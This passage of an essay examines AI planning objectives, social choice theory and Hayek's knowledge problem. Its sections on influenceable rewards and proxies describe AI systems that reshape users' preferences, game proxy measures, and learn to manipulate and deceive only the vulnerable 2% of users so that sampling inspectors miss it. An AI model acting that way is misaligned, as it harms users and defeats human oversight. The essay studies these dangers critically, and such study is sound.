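| Predicted endorsement | How many people would approve of a statement or plan | Whoever decides whose approval counts | The objection lowers the score until the dissenter comes round |
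| Purchases weighted by price | What people buy, at market prices | Consumers, in proportion to their spending | The objection counts only as a refusal to buy |
| Extrapolated wishes | What people would want if they knew more and thought longer | The programmers who define the method, at least to begin with | The objection counts only if a wiser version of the dissenter would share it |
| A ruler's targets | Progress towards goals such as higher steel output | The ruler | The objection matters only if it slows progress |

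Adding up everyone's gains and losses is the utilitarian method that Jeremy Bentham pioneered in the eighteenth century. The economist Amartya Sen, in *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), objects that it ignores how the total is shared out. He gives the example of someone who gets less enjoyment from income because of a disability. A planner maximising total enjoyment would give that person less money, since the same money would produce more enjoyment for others.

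An AI mediator that drafts statements to win wide agreement is optimising roughly for predicted endorsement. It can raise its score by revising a statement to suit people's views or by influencing people to endorse it. It can also make the statement vaguer, since few people would reject, for example, a promise to manage a reservoir responsibly.

McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, considers an economy in which machines do all the work, including the management. Its objective is to maximise consumption weighted by market price, so people "vote" for products by buying them. Someone who spends $1,000 a day has as many votes as 50 people who spend $20 each. McAllester accepts that this is a problem and notes that purchases would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income, but he sets fairness aside. Purchases also can't express some opinions,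 since a person can decline to buy a doorbell camera but cannot vote against the cameras on the neighbours' doors. A government that stopped a critic's basic income would take away both their vote and their means of buying food.

Replacing a central planner with competing agents would not change this objective. McAllester draws on a theorem by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, which says that, in a simplified model, a production plan is optimal if and only if there are internal prices at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit. Profit-seeking agents could therefore produce the same goods as a planner, and could neglect the same people.

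Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a superintelligence should pursue people's extrapolated wishes. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's extrapolated wish is for box B. In harder cases, the AI would have to predict how years of learning and reflection would change someone's mind.

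Yudkowsky's design gives objections extra weight. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and a strong, clear objection from 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. But the AI would count the objections it predicts people would have after reflection, not the ones they actually voice. Yudkowsky saw that this is dangerous when humans do it. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he wrote, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests. He thought an AI needed different precautions, such as shutting down if people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate. Those would help only if the AI was honest and worked as he intended. Since nobody could check a prediction about Fred's views after decades of reflection, a government that controlled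 the AI could claim Fred's support for almost anything.

### Ninety winners and ten losers

Suppose a rule gives 90 people 2 units of benefit each and leaves 10 others worse off by 10 units each. The gains come to 180 and the losses to 100, so the net benefit is 80. If each winner gave up 1.2 units to compensate the losers, each loser would receive 10.8 units, and all 100 people would end up 0.8 units ahead. The net benefit would still be 80, because compensation only moves benefits from some people to others.

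If the system persuades the ten losers not to mind, their reported losses disappear and the total rises to 180. Not counting them has the same effect. Other ways of scoring the rule give different results:

| | Sum | People objecting | Position of the worst-off person counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule without compensation | 80 | 10 | −10 |
| Winners compensate losers | 80 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Losers persuaded not to mind | 180 | 0 | 0 |
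| Losers not counted | 180 | 0 | 2 |

Compensation doesn't increase the sum, so a system that maximises the sum will avoid it if arranging it uses any resources. Preference shaping or exclusion increases the sum by 100 units. Compensation helps a system that minimises objections, but persuasion and exclusion work equally well. The encyclopedia entry *Sen, Amartya K. (1933–)* connects the philosopher John Rawls with a third approach, which judges a rule by its worst-off person. Under that approach, compensation scores better than persuasion, but exclusion still scores best.

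Some persuasion is harmless. If the ten had misunderstood the rule and were never going to lose anything, explaining this to them would also raise the total to 180, and rightly so. But the total would be the same if fear had made them stop objecting.

Designers can remove the reward for exclusion by adding up everything good in people's lives instead of the effects of one rule. Suppose each of the 100 people starts with 50 units. With the rule, the total is 5,080. Leaving out the ten losers cuts it to 4,680, because the good in the rest of their lives is no longer counted. The designers would have to use the total, because the average rises from 50.8 to 52 when the ten are left out. Neither the total nor the average removes the reward for preference shaping.

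### Arrow's theorem

Mathematics supports Hayek's doubt that voting can produce a planner's ranking. Suppose the three councillors with rival water plans each rank all three uses. The first ranks farms first, then households, then fish. The second ranks households first, then fish, then farms. The third ranks fish first, then farms, then households. By two votes to one, farms beat households, households beat fish, and fish beat farms, so majority voting produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

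In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other methods have problems too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states his result, if there are more than two alternatives, no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking can meet five conditions at once:

1. Unrestricted domain: it works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. Social ordering: it always produces a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties but never with circles.
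3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, so does the social ranking.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of any two alternatives depends only on how individuals rank those two.
5. Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows.

Arrow's theorem does not show that planning needs a tyrant. A "dictator" in Arrow's sense is someone whose strict preferences always match society's, which need not involve any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* imagines a committee member called Zelig who always adopts the opinions of whoever sits closest. On a committee of three he is always in the majority, so he counts as a dictator although he only follows others. A real tyrant might not count as one. A ruler's targets are a fixed ranking imposed whatever people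 want, and the entry points out that such a ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except weak Pareto, including the condition that there be no dictator.

Arrow's theorem also covers only methods that use rankings and ignore how strongly people feel. It doesn't apply to a system that compares the sizes of different people's gains and losses, as the sum of 80 does. Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense. Anyone who accepts them still has to decide how much one person's loss counts against another's gain, and a dissenter may reject the answer.

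A system that works from rankings has to break at least one of the conditions, and breaking some of them gives it power over people without the use of threats. If it allows circles, whoever sets the order of votes can choose the winner. In the water example, if the first vote is between farms and households and the winner then faces fish, fish win. If the first vote is between households and fish and the winner then faces farms, farms win.

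If the designers drop unrestricted domain, majority voting can work well. For example, people often have a favourite tax rate and like other rates less the further they are from it. When everyone's preferences fit such a pattern, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative. Evidence from deliberative polls is consistent with discussion helping people reach this kind of pattern. Free discussion is a good way to produce it, but a system could also produce it by discouraging unusual opinions.

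People may also lie about their rankings. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule accepts every set of rankings, always picks one winner and can pick at least three different ones, it either lets one voter decide every result or sometimes rewards a voter for lying. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a single voter out of 15 changes the winner by submitting a false ranking. The possibility of lying would be a reason for a system that relied on such reports to read people's messages, as with the mediator in Ana and Ben's bicycle deal.

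### Sen's liberal paradox

Most people think some decisions belong to the individual, whatever the majority wants. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, gives the examples of the colour of your walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly. He proved that even a very weak version of this principle can conflict with giving people what they all prefer. No method of combining preferences can meet these four conditions at once:

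1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. The social preferences never form a circle.
3. If everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, so does society.
4. At least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of alternatives.

In Sen's example, two people called Lewd and Prude disagree about who should read the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads it, his second is that he reads it himself, and his last is that nobody does. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is that he reads it himself, and his last is that Lewd does.

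Each has the final say over his own reading. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it, so society ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so society ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so society must also rank "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", which makes its ranking circular.

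The paradox does not imply that anyone has to be coerced. If both men do as they like, Lewd reads the book and Prude leaves it alone, but they miss an outcome they would both prefer. A system that pursued every unanimous improvement would have to get Prude to read the book. He might agree to this in a contract, but once Lewd had promised not to read it, Prude would do better by leaving it unopened, so someone would have to watch him to make sure he read it.

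One way out of the paradox is to let people agree unanimously on a general code of rights, then leave them alone to use those rights. Another is to assume that people are tolerant and do not care what others read. It is reasonable to hope for such tolerance, but making it a target is dangerous because a planner could try to achieve it by changing people. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* finds that the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom is vulnerable to a version of the same paradox, so the problem is not limited to Sen's definition.

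Changing people's motives might not make them easier to govern. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026) studies people who each do the best they can for the others. This solves simple dilemmas like the one on the fishing lake. But if a planner wants rules that work whatever people's preferences are, without knowing them, the only efficient rules that such altruists can carry out are dictatorial in the technical sense. Groups of three or more self-interested people can also carry out efficient rules that aren't dictatorial. The result depends on an unusual kind of altruism, and studies that build concern for others into people's preferences have mostly been more encouraging. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a society of altruists would need no politics.

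### Proxies and Goodhart's law

No system can directly observe how well people's lives are going, so designers have to use a measurable proxy for what they want. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. Soviet output targets are a well-known example.

Suppose a council judges its water-sharing assistant by the number of complaints. At first there are 100 a month, and fixing leaks and correcting bills brings them down to 60. The remaining problems are expensive to fix, so the cheapest way to get from 60 to 20 is to make the complaint form longer. Complaint numbers were a useful measure while fixing real problems was also the cheapest way to reduce them, and the early success would have given the council more confidence in the measure.

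Yudkowsky's extreme example is an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A more ordinary failure would be closer to totalitarianism. A system scored on how many people say they support it could raise its score by making them say so. Totalitarian parties demanded displays of enthusiasm in the name of a doctrine, but a system with a badly chosen proxy could demand them without one.

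Leaving values out of the objective also causes harm. Yudkowsky compares human values to a sum with hundreds of terms. An AI whose objective included only ten of them might sacrifice people's liberty to keep them safe, because it would give up any amount of an omitted value for a small gain in an included one.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, calculates how much welfare a user can lose when an AI delegate optimises a proxy for it. Suppose the proxy is never off by more than 3 units. An option worth 10 and an option worth 4 could then both score 7, and if the delegate picks the worse one, the user loses 6 units. Under some technical conditions, the loss can never be more than twice the largest error. This limit is reassuring only if the proxy is accurate for every option the delegate could choose. A more capable delegate has more options, including some on which nobody has tested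 the proxy.

### Rewards that a system can influence

Standard training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an AI can change the person whose ratings it is trying to increase. In the paper's model, the person's ratings depend on their state of mind, which the AI's actions can change.

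In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, so he rates the first one −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each new one +100. The total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each counted as he gives it, will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

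Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases with one irreversible change of mind. An AI that plans far enough ahead will change the person if that gives it a higher average score in the long run than leaving them alone. An economic planner might have to look decades ahead, and over that time a small yearly gain from more contented citizens could outweigh a large effort to change them.

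"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either rewards unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. In one example, an AI can influence whether a user called Bob believes conspiracy theories. Optimising for Bob's original preferences would protect him if he started out sceptical. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one, and pull him back if he changed his mind. Applied to a whole country, this objective could preserve the prejudices of whichever generation was alive when the system learned it.

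Scoring the AI by Bob's final opinion is worse, since it could score well by converting him in a single step. This resembles judging a mediator by whether people endorse the result afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings is similar, which might help explain why models flatter people. Planning only one step ahead removes some incentives to influence people, but not the incentive to produce clickbait, which gets attention now and loses trust later.

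Extrapolated volition has been classed as a "privileged" objective, meaning that it treats one set of preferences as correct. Someone has to choose that set, and even then the AI might change people so that they no longer hold those preferences. For example, a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet might hate the life once he has it, but an AI serving his original ambition would keep him writing.

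An AI could avoid all this by never influencing anyone, but in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues give, it would then have to do nothing. They also propose that an AI should act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to what would happen if the AI did nothing. In Bob's case, this rule also prevents the AI from acting at all.

Ratings alone are not enough to tell which influence is acceptable. Bob's ratings could equally describe a man who hates running but comes to love it after an app coaxes him into it. Many people would welcome that app, and teachers and therapists change people's preferences all the time.

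A system that optimises for users' approval may learn to manipulate them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained to win approval from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A coordinating system that did this would be hard to catch. At that rate, an inspector who sampled 20 users at random would have about a two in three chance of missing every vulnerable one.

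*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) moves from one user to a whole population, whose values also change as new generations replace old ones and when circumstances shift suddenly. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that developers should measure and govern how AI influences the formation of preferences, not just ask whether a system satisfies them. This change of focus is sensible, but measuring everyone's changing preferences would require intimate records of what people want. Researchers could reduce the danger of such records by studying volunteers or small samples.

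### Rights as fixed constraints

Designers could treat rights as limits that the system may not cross, instead of including them in the sum. Suppose the ten losers have a right to full compensation. The system can then adopt the rule only if the 90 winners pay it, no matter what total the system could reach by other means.

The right needs protection from persuasion, or the system could talk the ten into waiving it. But banning waivers would stop someone who really didn't mind from generously giving up the right. The town could allow waivers only after independent advice and forbid the system from asking for them. A right to be counted would protect people from being excluded. Perrier's model includes something similar, since every human counts and the list of who counts is settled before trading begins.

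Sen's paradox shows that a system that respects rights will sometimes miss a change that everyone wants. That loss is usually small compared with the protection rights give against a powerful planner. A complete ban on influencing people would do far more harm, because it would rule out even announcing a water shortage, and doing nothing doesn't help when a reservoir is running dry.

A narrower rule could score each decision by the objections people recorded before the system contacted them. The system then couldn't improve its score by persuading people or by correcting an honest mistake, so a separate body might have to correct such mistakes.

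### Welfare measures that include autonomy

Perrier also proposes a broader measure of welfare. A standard theorem in economics shows that, under certain conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem takes people's preferences as given. In Perrier's version, a person's welfare depends on what they consume, their rights to make their own choices, and the institutions around them. Satisfying a preference that someone else induced is not the same as satisfying one the person formed freely.

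The theorem still holds with this measure, but only under extra conditions. One is that nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs or preferences unless they pay compensation or rules govern the manipulation. Otherwise a company could sell good products cheaply and still leave its customers worse off by manipulating them.

How well this protects the ten losers depends on how the system uses the measure. Suppose it subtracts 5 units for each person whose preferences it changes. Persuading all ten then scores 130, which still beats 80. Persuasion scores worse only when the penalty exceeds 10 units per person, the size of the loss it hides. If autonomy is just one term in a sum, the system will override it whenever the gain is large enough. A fixed right holds however large the gain. Perrier's model allows for both penalties and fixed rights.

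Any such penalty requires the system, or its inspectors, to know which preferences the system caused. Perrier sets out conditions for an economy to meet but gives no test for telling an induced preference from a free one. The model also compares outcomes only under the same institutions, so an economy under heavy censorship could count as efficient because nobody could do better while the censorship lasted.

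### Plural objectives

A system with several objectives has less to gain from distorting any one of them. A council could judge the water-sharing assistant by shortages, complaints and the number of households that leave the scheme. The assistant could reduce complaints by making the complaint form longer, but that might also drive households away. The number leaving is a useful measure only while households are free to leave, so compulsory enrolment would deprive the council of one of its best measures and also trap residents in the scheme.

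The council still has to combine the results. If it turns them into one weighted total, the assistant has a single objective again, and someone has to choose the weights. If it uses only rankings, Arrow's theorem applies to the criteria as it does to voters. Ranking three plans by health, cost and liberty could produce a cycle, as the councillors' rankings of farms, households and fish did.

The system could instead recommend one plan over another only when every criterion favours it, and leave the other choices to a vote. It would then never have to weigh liberty against water. But any one criterion could block a recommendation, which favours existing arrangements even if they are unfair. This approach suits an adviser or a mediator better than a system that has to divide up the water every morning, whether or not the criteria agree.

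## Whether AI can gather and use the knowledge that planners lacked

Even with an objective, a planner needs to know what people want, what every workshop can make and which lorries are half empty today. Economists argued for much of the twentieth century about whether any central authority could learn and use all this. If none can, a central AI planner would serve people badly, though it might still be able to control them.

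### The calculation debate

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not use its resources sensibly. Suppose it can build a bridge from steel or concrete. In a market economy, a builder would compare prices, which reflect how much other buyers want the same materials. If the state owns every steelworks and cement plant, nobody trades steel or cement, so they have no market prices. The planners then can't tell which bridge would use up more of what people value.

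In the 1930s, the Polish socialist economist Oskar Lange accepted that planners need prices and credited Mises with making socialists face the problem, but he thought planners could find prices by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for steel. If factories ordered 120,000 tonnes at that price and the steelworks offered only 100,000, the board would raise the price until the two amounts matched.

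Planners can also calculate prices directly. Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet economist whose theorem McAllester uses, worked out how to find the best plan when resources are limited. Each resource in that plan has a shadow price, which is how much one more unit of it could improve the plan.

Suppose a factory has 120 hours of machine time and 100 hours of labour a week. A plough takes one hour of each and is worth 3 points to the planners. A pump takes two hours of machine time and one of labour, and is worth 4 points. The best plan is 80 ploughs and 20 pumps, worth 320 points. With one more hour of machine time, the factory could make 79 ploughs and 21 pumps, worth 321 points, so the shadow price of machine time is 1 point. An extra hour of labour would instead allow 82 ploughs and 19 pumps, worth 322 points, so the shadow price of labour is 2 points. A manager who knows only these two prices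 can judge a new product. A rake that takes half an hour of each uses resources worth 1.5 points, so it is worth making only if the planners value it above that.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted that someone with all the facts could work out the best plan by logic, and would need something like shadow prices. His objection was that nobody has all the facts. One person knows of an idle machine, another knows that a ship is about to sail half empty, and both facts may be out of date by tomorrow. Statistics lose much of this detail because they group things that differ in quality or location. A report that a region has 500 spare lorries doesn't show that one of them is refrigerated and a mile from a farm with unsold milk. Some knowledge is also tacit, meaning people can use it but can't easily put it into words, as when a baker feels that dough is ready.

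Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot", who knows the local facts, and that prices give him what he needs to know about everyone else. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less without needing to know why.

According to Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (2024), neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) tries to supply one. It gives a computer-checked proof that no algorithm can decide, for every possible economy and goal, whether some allocation would achieve that goal. But a planner deals with only one economy and can settle for a plan that is good enough. Similarly, no program can determine for all programs whether they will eventually stop, yet engineers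 often prove that particular programs do. The practical problem Hayek raised is a bigger obstacle for planners, and it is also the one that better AI might overcome.

### How AI could favour central control

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI makes central control more efficient because it turns local knowledge into data that a company can copy and lets one decision-maker process much more data. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customers wanted peppermint ice cream, but a retailer's software can now learn this from sales records.

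One of their examples is a chain of cafés. Each manager can put effort into learning local tastes, and has more reason to do so if she owns her café, because she could then carry on alone if negotiations with headquarters failed. If her knowledge can't leave her head, headquarters gains nothing by owning the café, which is useless without what she knows. In that case local ownership is always more efficient, as Hayek would expect. Once AI can copy her knowledge, the answer depends on four quantities:

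- **λ, the coordination gain:** how many times more an extra unit of effort produces when headquarters directs the cafés together. If λ is 1, there is no gain.
- **α, local autonomy:** what an extra unit of effort produces when a manager works alone, as a share of what it produces when she works with headquarters. It ranges from 0 to 1.
- **N:** the number of cafés.
- **K:** the number of cafés whose information headquarters can process.

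If the cafés are alike, central ownership is more efficient whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The fraction N/K appears because only the K cafés that headquarters can keep track of benefit from coordination, while all N managers lose their independence. The term with α reflects the effort that managers stop making when they have nothing to fall back on. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, the threshold falls quickly as K rises:

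| Cafés that headquarters can process (K) | Coordination gain above which central ownership wins (λ) |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 12 |
| 25 | about 4.8 |
| 50 | about 2.4 |
| 100 | about 1.2 |

If headquarters can process information from only ten of the 100 cafés, coordination has to make effort about 12 times as productive, which few businesses could expect. If it can process information from all 100, the gain needed is just over 20%.

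The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A chain below the threshold might still do better under central ownership, for instance if effort at headquarters matters much more than the managers' does. The formula therefore never shows that local ownership is better.

It also measures the surplus that people in a firm produce together, not how free they are. In the model, everyone jointly chooses the form of ownership at the start, but few people choose their state. Local autonomy, α, roughly measures how easily a manager could leave, since it reflects how well the manager could do alone. The threshold falls as α falls, so the case for central ownership is strongest where people are least able to leave. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also see an advantage in headquarters being able to enforce agreements by withholding access to its whole network. A café manager might lose a franchise that way,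 but if a state allocated food and housing like this, people who disobeyed could lose necessities.

The model assumes that managers can't form partnerships without headquarters, so it leaves out an alternative that matters to defenders of voluntary coordination. If AI delegates could negotiate joint plans between independent cafés, the owners might get much of the gain from coordination and keep their cafés.

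Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from American retailing. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, call in extra staff and even hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987. The four largest retailers' market share has grown from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Across the economy, firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger.

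The rise in market concentration fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument, but most of it happened before modern AI, and a company's market share doesn't show who makes the decisions inside it. Private-equity firms have also bought up many small businesses, which raises concentration whether or not software improves. When Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in 2025, the shop made no profit, although Brynjolfsson and Hitzig can imagine a future version doing much better.

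Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss several forces that favour local decisions. AI has little data on rare situations and unusual tastes. A local machine can react faster than a remote one, which is why a rover on Mars has to steer itself. People may want human judges and doctors even if AI performs better, and laws can require them. AI could also give local decision-makers more knowledge, for example by providing an independent café with forecasts that only a chain could once afford. They still expect much more centralisation, because they think AI will get better at handling rare cases and coordination will remain valuable where businesses depend heavily on one another.

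### A simulated contest between a planner and a market

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computer planner with a simulated market in the same invented economies, each with 150 sectors. The planner used a table of how much each sector needs from the others. Suppose making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. To deliver 95 tonnes of steel to customers, the economy has to make 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal, because mining that coal uses five tonnes of steel. In the market, 140 firms adjusted their output over ten rounds as prices rose and fell.

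A score combined 11 kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality and violations of rights. The planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the market, and the planner did better in every simulated economy. In an invented fuel crisis, about 8% of demand for essentials went unmet under the planner and 78% in the market.

Fernández Salguero concedes that the design favoured the planner. In a representative economy, 61 of the 150 sectors (40.7%) had no firm, because the program assigned firms to sectors at random and didn't let new ones enter. Only the planner used the table of inputs. It also had a rule that prioritised essentials, while the market had no emergency measures such as rationing or public reserves.

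The program also recorded zero rights violations whatever the planner did, so the benchmark could not have detected coercion. A separate test, which searched for attacks that would make the planner fail, included a heavy penalty for violating rights, but the penalty could never apply.

The benchmark is better evidence about computing power than about gathering knowledge. The program solved a production system with 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second, so arithmetic on this scale is no longer a serious obstacle. But the planner started with detailed information about capacity, production methods and local conditions, and its estimates of demand were wrong by only about 3% on average. Hayek asked how a planner could get such information.

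### Knowledge that does not exist until people act

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that optimists about AI planning blur the differences between kinds of knowledge. Sales records can show how much bread a town buys, but no record shows how many people would become regulars at a Korean bakery if the town has never had one.

In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou (2025) replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that people often create economic knowledge by acting independently, so predicting their actions does not amount to discovering what they could do. He also distinguishes simulated prices from market prices, which emerge as owners compete and make profits or losses. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* adds that AI models learn from data that markets have already produced. A planner that abolished markets would cut off its supply of that data.

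Markets make many mistakes as they discover what people want. Gmeiner and Harper note in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation* that about 40% of new consumer products fail, and that half of the American businesses founded in 2012 did not survive five years. In their view, markets have outperformed planners because losses quickly end bad ideas. They also warn that a comprehensive planning system would treat an entrepreneur as an anomaly because her work isn't in the plan, and that officials would then stop her.

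This objection is strong against a planner that forbids unplanned activity, but weaker against one that allows it. A public planner could let anyone open a bakery, set aside money for experiments and copy the ones that worked. AI can also produce new knowledge, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out with the example of protein structures. Even so, people would have to be free to try things that the planner expected to fail. Totalitarian rule takes away much of that freedom, so a totalitarian planner would learn less than a more tolerant one with the same AI.

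In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, Daron Acemoglu agrees with Hayek that some knowledge can't be put into statistics, and doubts that even a very powerful language model could handle it. But he questions whether markets will keep knowledge dispersed, since a few large companies lead AI development and much of humanity might come to rely on the same model for information. He thinks governments may now need to regulate AI companies to preserve the decentralisation that Hayek valued, although Hayek's followers have often used his essay to oppose regulation.

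### Data corrupted by fear

A government that frightens people gets worse information from them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn the concentration of information, a handicap for twentieth-century dictatorships, into an advantage. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI could instead reinforce a dictatorship's illusions. Officials falsify figures that affect their careers, and AI trained on those figures repeats the errors. If an official exaggerates a district's harvest, for example, the planner may take too much grain and leave farmers to eat their seed. If the official also hides the next poor harvest, the planner will keep taking too much. Democracies also have biased data, but their journalists and opposition parties can expose it.

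Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, tested a similar argument on Chinese censorship. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, reports that Yang took 10 million posts from the social network Weibo and scored them with a Chinese company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. The AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, because people who censor themselves leave few examples of dissent for it to learn from. More data of the same kind hardly helped, but Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped considerably, so free discussion abroad can make censorship at home more effective.

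Censorship can work even when it is imperfect. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that platforms still rely on human reviewers for ambiguous posts, and that the authorities can be slow to react to new forms of protest, such as holding up blank sheets of paper. But it also describes how a user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about Xi Jinping and immortality in 2025, and the message never arrived.

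Predicting who will rebel is harder than blocking a phrase, because rebels are rare. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. If it is 99% accurate, it will probably catch nearly all ten, but will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police can't investigate them all carefully, and punishing them all would create new enemies. A less sensitive system would flag fewer innocent people, but would miss some of the real threats.

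Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that better AI can't remove this trade-off, but it could make the trade-off much less severe. At 99.999% accuracy, the same scan would flag only about ten innocent people. Whether any system could become that accurate depends on the data, which will change as people who fear being flagged change how they behave.

Fear distorts some kinds of data much more than others. A satellite can photograph a wheat field whatever the local official reports, and a meter can measure how much electricity a factory uses. AI might therefore correct much of the false reporting that misled Soviet and Chinese planners about output. It would help planners much less to learn whether people wanted the output, or what they thought of the government.

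### Whether a bad planner can still control people

Poor information can bring a regime down. Farrell's examples are East Germany and Tunisia, where discontent built up quietly until a crisis set off a collapse. Bad planning also gives people a shared grievance, because everyone notices empty shops. It leaves less money for surveillance, which is expensive. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent about 1.33 trillion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion. If a system often punishes innocent people by mistake, they learn that obedience won't protect them.

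But coercion takes much less knowledge than good planning. The town's water assistant would have to know how much water each garden and family needs to share out a reservoir well, but it could punish a household with only an address and control of a valve. In his Project Syndicate column, Acemoglu makes the same point about the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, so the famine was not caused by a failure to calculate the right allocation.

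Regimes can also make up for poor information with violence. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how Iran installed AI cameras to find women who broke its dress code. The cameras did not stop women from defying the code, or millions of people from protesting in January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. A reader who commented on Farrell's article doubted that China's Communist Party, in power since 1949, had ever needed especially good data on what people thought.

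People may obey an inaccurate system if they believe it is accurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching them. The bluff weakens once people see the system make obvious mistakes. But a threat to withhold food works even if people know the system is inaccurate, and bad planning could make that threat more powerful by causing food shortages.

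Repression and bad decisions can also reinforce each other. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* presents a model in which repression makes a dictator temporarily safer but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore appoints loyal subordinates over competent ones, which makes serious mistakes more likely. In the 2019 essay *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine*, Farrell predicted that combining AI with authoritarian rule would make regimes more monstrous and less stable.

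The knowledge problem therefore limits a planner's ability to provide for people much more than its ability to control them. It may shorten a regime's life, but Stalin ruled for about a quarter of a century despite planning failures. An AI planner that solved the problem and kept the shops full might need to threaten people less often, but if it was unaccountable, it would be harder to remove because fewer people would be angry enough to try.

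## How Soviet, Chinese and Chilean planning compare

Central planners in the Soviet Union, China and Chile all lacked facts they needed, but their governments used very different amounts of force. The Soviet and Chinese governments ruled through a single party, and millions of people starved under each. Chile's government was elected, and the army overthrew it in less than three years. Comparing the three helps to separate the effects of planning itself from the effects of its use by unaccountable rulers.

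### How Gosplan worked

The Soviet government set up Gosplan, its state planning commission, in 1921. Gosplan's main tool was the material balance, a table that compared the supply of a product with its planned uses. Suppose the country can make 100 tonnes of steel and has 5 in stock, but factories, railways and builders need 120. The planners have to raise the steelworks' target, cut somebody's allocation or find a substitute. Making more steel also takes more coal, so correcting one balance upsets others. Ministries were supposed to turn the finished balances into output targets for each factory.

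*Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005), a survey of research in the Stalin-era archives, found that Gosplan had much less control over the economy than Western textbooks used to assume. In the early 1930s its fullest balances covered only 30 raw materials, eight sources of energy and four types of machinery. It refused responsibility for deciding which factory should supply which customer. In 1929 Stalin had purged the specialists who argued for realistic growth rates, and those who remained stayed out of trouble by deciding as little as possible. Stalin mainly wanted Gosplan to tell him the truth, because almost everyone else who reported to him was answerable for the results.

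Soviet factories rarely had a settled plan. Researchers found only one final annual plan in the ministries' archives, for light industry in 1939. The rest were drafts that almost any superior could change. In 1946 the aviation minister complained that one plan would be better than a plan that changed twenty times. Gregory and Harrison conclude that Hayek was right to expect a government that plans the economy to avoid binding itself by general rules.

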